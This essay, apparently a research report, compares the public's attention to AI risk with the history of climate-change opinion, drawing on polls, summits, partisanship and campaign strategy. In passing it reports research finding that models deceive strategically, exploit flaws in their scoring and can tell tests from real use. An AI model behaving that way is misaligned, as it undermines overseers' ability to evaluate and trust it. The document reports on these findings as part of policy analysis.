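Of the two periods, 2000 to 2007 is the better match for AI, though not a close one. The AI recovery took about a year, while the climate recovery took three. The climate surge of 2006 and 2007 appears in newspapers from 27 countries, while nearly all the evidence on AI comes from American polls. Worry about AI is also mixed with fears for people's jobs, which wasn't true of worry about global warming in 2007.

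YouGov's extinction question will be the most useful to watch, because it is the only one of the three series that comes close to measuring fear of losing control. If the figure is still above 40% after a year without open letters or calls for a slowdown, concern about AI will have started to follow the same pattern as worry about the climate since 2017. A drop back to the mid-30s would make a cycle much more plausible.

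## Which features of the climate case does AI risk share?

People who want action on AI risk often look to the climate movement for advice. That advice is useful only if AI risk shares the features that raised and lowered attention to climate change. The table compares the two problems on those features.

| Feature | Climate change | AI risk | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts forecast the danger early | By the late 1970s | Years before ChatGPT | Close |
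| Scientists were the first messengers | Climate scientists such as Hansen | Hawking in 2014, AI scientists such as Hinton in 2023 | Partial |
| Most of the harm is in the future | True in 1988, less so now | True of loss of control, less so of fraud | Partial |
| A powerful industry is involved | Coal, oil and gas | AI companies and their investors | Close |
| The remedies are costly | Trillions of dollars for new energy systems | Mostly benefits delayed or given up | Partial |
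| People depend on the source of the danger | For more than a century | For a few years, with benefits still growing | Partial |
| One physical measure tracks it | Carbon dioxide concentration | No equivalent | Poor |
| Experts agree on the danger | Very largely, since about 2001 | They disagree widely | Poor |
| The industry's public position | Few admitted the problem for decades | Some leading developers issue warnings | Poor |
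| Pace | Decades | Months | Poor |
| American party alignment | Democrats want action, most Republicans don't | Half the public agrees with neither party | Poor so far |

### What the two have in common

In both cases, experts forecast a danger that most people could not yet see. Hansen was a climate modeler, but the people who first got AI risk into the news were a philosopher, a physicist and an entrepreneur. Scientists who had built the technology became prominent among those warning about it only in 2023.

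Soon after that year's pause letter, the software engineer Steve Newman published one of the fuller comparisons, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. He points out that each problem has a single cause with many effects. Greenhouse gases bring heatwaves, drought and rising seas, and more capable AI could bring misinformation, job losses and machines that escape human control. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, adds that both debates centre on a point of no return, and that a lack of political will is the main obstacle in both.

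Newman also thinks both problems have many contributors, so governments would have to act together. This similarity is weaker. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of AI companies and a dozen or two countries that matter. If those companies and countries wanted an agreement, it would be easier to police because there are so few of them.

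Downs's conditions for the issue-attention cycle are a better test of whether these similarities matter for public attention. The first is that most people suffer little directly from the problem, which is true of AI risk for now. The second is that a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the source of the problem. AI risk clearly meets this condition, since *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. It is doubtful that AI risk meets the third, that the problem isn't exciting to watch. Carbon dioxide is invisible and warming is slow, whereas a new AI model can do things that people want to watch.

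AI risk only partly shares the high cost of acting on climate change. Newman calls the money needed for AI safety trivial next to the trillions needed to replace the world's energy systems. That is right about safety research, but a slowdown in AI development would also delay any benefits from the technology. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Voters may still find such a delay easier to accept than higher prices. Opponents of the 2009 American climate bill could warn of higher energy prices in a recession, whereas people wouldn't see a three-year delay in a new medicine on their monthly bills.

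### No equivalent of carbon dioxide

Hansen could tell senators how far the Earth had warmed, in degrees. Nobody can give a figure like that for AI risk.

Researchers measure AI systems mostly by testing what they can do. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release don't reliably predict how a system behaves afterwards. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so tests might miss a dangerous ability. Nobody knows how to convert a 20% higher score on a programming test into a change in the chance that humans lose control. Newman adds that success would be just as hard to see, because it would be another year without a disaster.

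Having a clear measure, such as temperature, probably matters more for policy than for attention. The record heat of 1998 did not produce a peak in American climate coverage. But the 1.5°C limit was useful because it gave newspapers a deadline in 2018 and gave Greta Thunberg a document to hand to Congress. *Notes from the other existential risk* also describes a drawback. Many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, and campaigners had to explain why all was not lost when 2024 exceeded it. For AI, the obvious threshold is the point at which a system could escape control. As Newman says, we don't know where that is, so it can't serve as a target.

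### Experts who disagree about the size of the danger

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the harm would be so great. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for related work, has called such fears "complete B.S."

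More research has narrowed the disagreement only a little. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) graded studies on whether they measured what they claimed to and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. It found emerging evidence that models deceive strategically and exploit flaws in how they are scored, but the evidence on whether they understand their own situation was hotly contested. It rated the overall case as weak, and attributed this to immature testing methods rather than low risk.

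Climate science was further along at a similar stage, so reporters misled their readers by giving both sides equal space, though the same approach may describe the AI field accurately.

That should make alarm about AI easier to undermine. But scientific agreement protected the climate issue less than you might expect. The share of Americans who believed in global warming fell by 14 percentage points between 2008 and 2010, when the science was already largely settled.

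### Developers who warn about their own products

Leaders of the AI industry have publicly acknowledged the risk, whereas few people in the fossil fuel industry acknowledged the climate problem for much of its history. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, and all three supported a slowdown in 2026.

A warning is unusually credible when the person giving it stands to lose money from it. Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, says such a warning deserves heavy weight, but notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI signed the statement while pushing the technology forward harder than anyone. People who see a company warn about a product and then release it may conclude that the danger can't be so serious, or that the company can't be trusted. In a 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers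 did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

Part of the industry is also fighting regulation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Leading the Future, a network of American political spending groups, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. For comparison, opponents of the Kyoto Protocol spent $13 million on television advertisements in 1997.

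The campaign against AI regulation will probably use different arguments from the campaign against climate policy. Conservative think tanks in the 1990s mostly attacked the evidence for global warming. AI companies whose leaders have endorsed the warnings about AI would find it awkward to attack the evidence, so they are more likely to talk about economic growth and competition with China. If so, widespread denial of AI risk may never develop, though there could still be a long fight over the cost of regulation.

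### Faster change and daily use

Scientists in 1995 were saying much the same thing about the climate as in 1988. Between the first International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, and the second, in February 2026, AI agents went from reliably finishing programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to finishing ones that take about half an hour. Newer models have gone well beyond that.

Far more would therefore change during a long slump in attention to AI risk. Climate coverage slumped for about eight years after Copenhagen, which is about twice as long as ChatGPT has been available.

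Governments also had more climate institutions in place when coverage fell than they have for AI now. They kept passing climate laws, using ministries, agencies and a treaty that already existed. For AI, Chatonsky finds little beyond underfunded safety institutes and voluntary promises. That leaves out the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but Transformer reported in late 2025 that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay it. If the public lost interest in AI now, less work would continue than did on climate.

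However, AI is changing so quickly that an eight-year trough in attention is unlikely. Climate coverage fell when there was nothing new to report, but there is seldom a shortage of AI news, and the dip in fear of extinction after 2023 lasted less than two years. A series of short dips is more likely, though an important decision could still be made during any of them.

Daily use might also make people less worried about AI. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, and someone whose chatbot helped with a tax return may find it hard to imagine as a threat. People depend on petrol too, but few of them began to in the past four years. Familiarity can't be the only influence on opinion, though, because Americans' views of AI have become more negative since 2025 while use has kept growing.

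### Reports and summits

Both issues have an international scientific report and a series of summits. The bodies behind them are very different.

| Body | Origin | Members | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | UN bodies, 1988 | 195 countries | Full report every five to eight years |
| International AI Safety Report | The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain | Advisers from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 2025 and 2026 |
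| UN scientific panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts | Yearly, with the first full report due in 2027 |
| COPs | UN climate convention, 1992 | Nearly 200 countries | Yearly since 1995, except 2020 |
| AI summits | Successive host governments | No fixed membership | 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026 |

The biggest difference between the two scientific reports is who controls the text. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. The AI report's writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have full discretion over their text. Government nominees give only technical feedback, and the United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated one.

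Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes gathering evidence from forming a consensus. The AI report gathers evidence, while the IPCC also forms a consensus by having authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree. Where they can't agree, they state how sure they are in standard terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise something similar.

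Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed out that the IPCC's need for consensus lets governments press for cautious estimates, and that the IPCC has tended to understate the pace of change. They expected AI companies and their home governments to apply the same pressure. The AI report avoids this problem, but no government has endorsed its findings, which makes them easier to ignore.

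In a June 2026 essay, Chatonsky called for an independent UN body on AI, modelled on the IPCC, that would report about every six months. The UN had already created a similar panel that reports less often. Its 40 scientists and other experts, who serve in a personal capacity, published a preliminary report five days after the essay (UN 2026).

The climate record suggests that these reports will bring little attention to AI risk, since IPCC reports did little to raise coverage of climate change. The better argument for them is that governments need an agreed set of facts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites two researchers, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, who call shared scientific understanding a "precondition for progress" on climate change. But governments held the first COP in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and Perlo (2025) argues in *After Paris*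 that they therefore needn't wait for one on AI.

A treaty obliges countries to keep holding COPs and fixes their subject. The AI summits have no such treaty, so each host can choose a different subject, and hosts have moved from "safety" in 2023 to "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026. The American position changed just as much. Bommasani quotes Vice President Kamala Harris in 2023 promising to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" and Vice President J.D. Vance in 2025 saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

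The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration of 2025. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). AI companies made some voluntary promises, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts among the few tangible results. None of the four AI summits has produced a binding agreement, whereas the COPs had produced the Kyoto Protocol by their third meeting.

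This affects attention because reporters cover summits that have something to decide. The early COPs did not reliably make the news either, so the AI summits may yet do so. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in 2027 and wants it to focus on international law. The UN has also started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) asks whether the declarations from one series will influence the other.

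### Will AI divide the parties too?

In July 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 3,554 American adults which party they agreed with on 12 issues. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* that 22% chose the Democrats on AI, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. No other issue had a share choosing neither that was close to 51%. On the environment and climate, 44% agreed with the Democrats, 30% with the Republicans and 24% with neither.

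So neither party owns the issue, much as neither owned global warming in 1988. But some people who say "neither" presumably dislike what both parties propose, while others may not know what either proposes.

Democratic and Republican voters are already further apart on AI risk than they were on climate change in 1990, when there was hardly any gap. In YouGov's September poll, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. The questions differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

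Climate change split the parties when a Democratic president campaigned for a treaty, leading Republicans opposed it, and voters followed the politicians they trusted. Some of the same conditions exist for AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and there is plenty of money to spend on elections. But no party has made AI risk its cause. Bernie Sanders, on the left, is outspoken about the danger, and so are some Republicans. Commenters on *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cite Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida as examples.

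The partisan gap will probably widen when Congress votes on a major AI bill, because voters will then have clear signals to follow. It need not become as wide as the gap on climate change, because worries about children, jobs and data centres are common in both parties. A Republican senator who shares those worries has less reason to treat AI risk as a Democratic issue. Agreement between the parties would be most threatened if a president whom half the country dislikes led a campaign to slow AI down.

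### Advice on staying out of party politics

Jeffrey Heninger's *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts, draws lessons for other movements from how American environmentalism became partisan. He argues that the partisan split was avoidable. Environmentalists allied themselves with Al Gore and other Democrats while neglecting Republicans who were still open to persuasion. He mainly advises movements to build relationships in both parties and to keep doing so after a split has begun. He also warns against badly designed bills, such as President Clinton's failed energy tax of 1993, because they give opponents something to rally against.

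Much of the climate evidence supports him. The parties agreed in 1990, and parties in several other countries kept agreeing for decades. Merkley and Stecula's finding that Republicans reacted against prominent Democrats also suggests that a wider range of messengers would have helped.

Two things count against the advice. Organised conservatives saw a climate treaty as a threat to free markets, so they would probably have fought it whoever supported it. Campaigners also had Republican allies later, including John McCain and Newt Gingrich in 2008, but within about a year the party had turned against climate action. Allies in both parties seem much less able to repair a split than they may be to prevent one.

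Agreement between the parties doesn't guarantee laws, as the failed climate bills of 1988 showed. The better argument for Heninger's approach is that the partisan law of 2022 didn't last.

Heninger also warns activists against mission creep, or taking on goals outside their original purpose. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* mainly makes the same point, arguing that an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth would lose credibility by posting about zoning reform between television appearances. The advice is sensible, but mission creep poorly explains how the climate gap began. The think-tank documents that McCright and Dunlap examined mostly disputed the evidence for warming or warned that climate policies would do harm. Campaigners could not have avoided those objections by keeping quiet about other subjects.

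Heninger suggests working on local issues because they cut across party lines. This is easy to apply to AI, since data centres are local and most people don't want one nearby. But a group founded to prevent loss of control that now campaigns on electricity bills has changed its mission, so this suggestion conflicts with the advice to stick to the original mission.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

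In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about harm close to people's own lives. They say warnings of extinction fail because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

In October 2025, researchers showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method forces a choice, whereas people asked to rate messages one at a time tend to rate them all highly. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall.

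The result fits other surveys. *Notes from the other existential risk* reports that when Anthropic asked people about their worries, 64% named job loss and 27% named rogue AI. The result also resembles the finding that Americans worry more about polluted drinking water than about global warming.

The experiment measured only which message people found more compelling, so one theme had to come last even if all six work. It tested three sentences about extinction, a small sample of what campaigners could say. The researchers did not check whether participants later signed a petition or called a politician. In their focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw the threat as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

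The evidence from climate history on alarming messages is mixed. Thunberg's message was very alarming, and the protests it inspired raised concern in Germany. There was never much evidence that frightening messages caused the decline of 2009. Alarm did fade quickly after climate films, but alarm about jobs may fade quickly too.

The harder problem is that people might ask for measures that don't reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Many climate laws deal with saving energy, and insulating a house cuts its carbon dioxide emissions even if the owner only cares about the heating bill. But a law that protects call-centre workers does nothing to keep a powerful AI system under control. Concrete messages would help with loss of control only if they led to measures that also address it, such as independent testing before release or limits on how fast companies build new models. Trippenbach and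 colleagues hope that general demand for regulation will lead to such measures, but haven't shown that it does.

### Organisations and a mass movement

Newman argues that campaigners should build organisations and relationships now, so that a workable policy is ready when politicians want one. His example is the 2022 American climate law, much of which came from groups that had spent years on the details. Congress has since repealed most of it, so it is a weaker example than when he wrote. Britain's Climate Change Act is a better one, because Friends of the Earth already had a specific law to propose when attention surged in 2006.

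The objection to a long-term strategy is that it may take too long. Perlo counts 21 years of COPs before the Paris Agreement, which was itself too weak. Newman expected the most serious AI dangers to be some way off, but people who expect them within a few years can't rely on a plan that takes decades.

Others want a mass movement. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that AI campaigners should copy climate activists and use "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, thinks social movements are well suited to dealing with a fast and unpredictable technology. *Notes from the other existential risk* uses the philosopher Roman Krznaric's theory that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old ones. According to the essay, AI already has policy ideas and has had some frightening incidents, but it lacks a movement.

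The youth strikes are somewhat encouraging, since they coincided with a large rise in the priority Germans gave the environment. But the strikes came after years of growing concern, and the 2015 marches had no such effect. AI campaigners may not yet have enough worried people to draw on. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, said in 2024 that its protests were often very small because people who understood AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

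Two objections in Transformer's article concern who would join a broad AI safety movement. The researcher Anton Leicht thinks AI safety is ill-suited to a broad coalition, which would simplify the message until it led to bad policy. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, expects allies who understand the subject poorly to take over, and cites arguments about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate the public, but concedes that the climate movement holds together because everyone in it wants less warming. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superhuman machines don't yet share such a goal.

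Leicht also fears that extreme protesters would discredit moderate groups. The climate evidence is mildly reassuring, since Brehm and Gruhl found no sign that blockades in Germany put people off. But their finding applies to peaceful lawbreaking, not violence. Violence became a concern for AI groups in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

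### Is climate change the right comparison?

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the British movement against slavery to climate change as a model. That movement changed public opinion quickly, although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. It still took 20 years from the founding of its main committee to the ban on the slave trade.

Public opinion on AI may resemble opinion on nuclear power more closely than opinion on climate change. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries, found strong support for regulating AI and a general preference for safety over innovation. It compares these attitudes to those on nuclear energy, where support for regulation has been very sensitive to striking events. Newman finds nuclear weapons a better guide than climate change in one respect. Clean energy can now be the cheaper option, but he doubts that safe AI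 will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI, so governments would have to keep imposing restrictions.

If the nuclear comparison is right, a single accident could change opinion on AI far more than any storm has changed opinion on climate change. Investigators can often trace an AI failure to a particular system and the company that made it, whereas a flood has many causes, and Hansen could not blame one drought on the greenhouse effect.

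An accident alone may not be enough to hold public attention. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes the reaction in 2026 to a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that involved an OpenAI system. After the initial shock, some people pointed out that it was a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage turned to other subjects. By contrast, Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Those searches had stayed near zero through the pause letter and the Bletchley summit.
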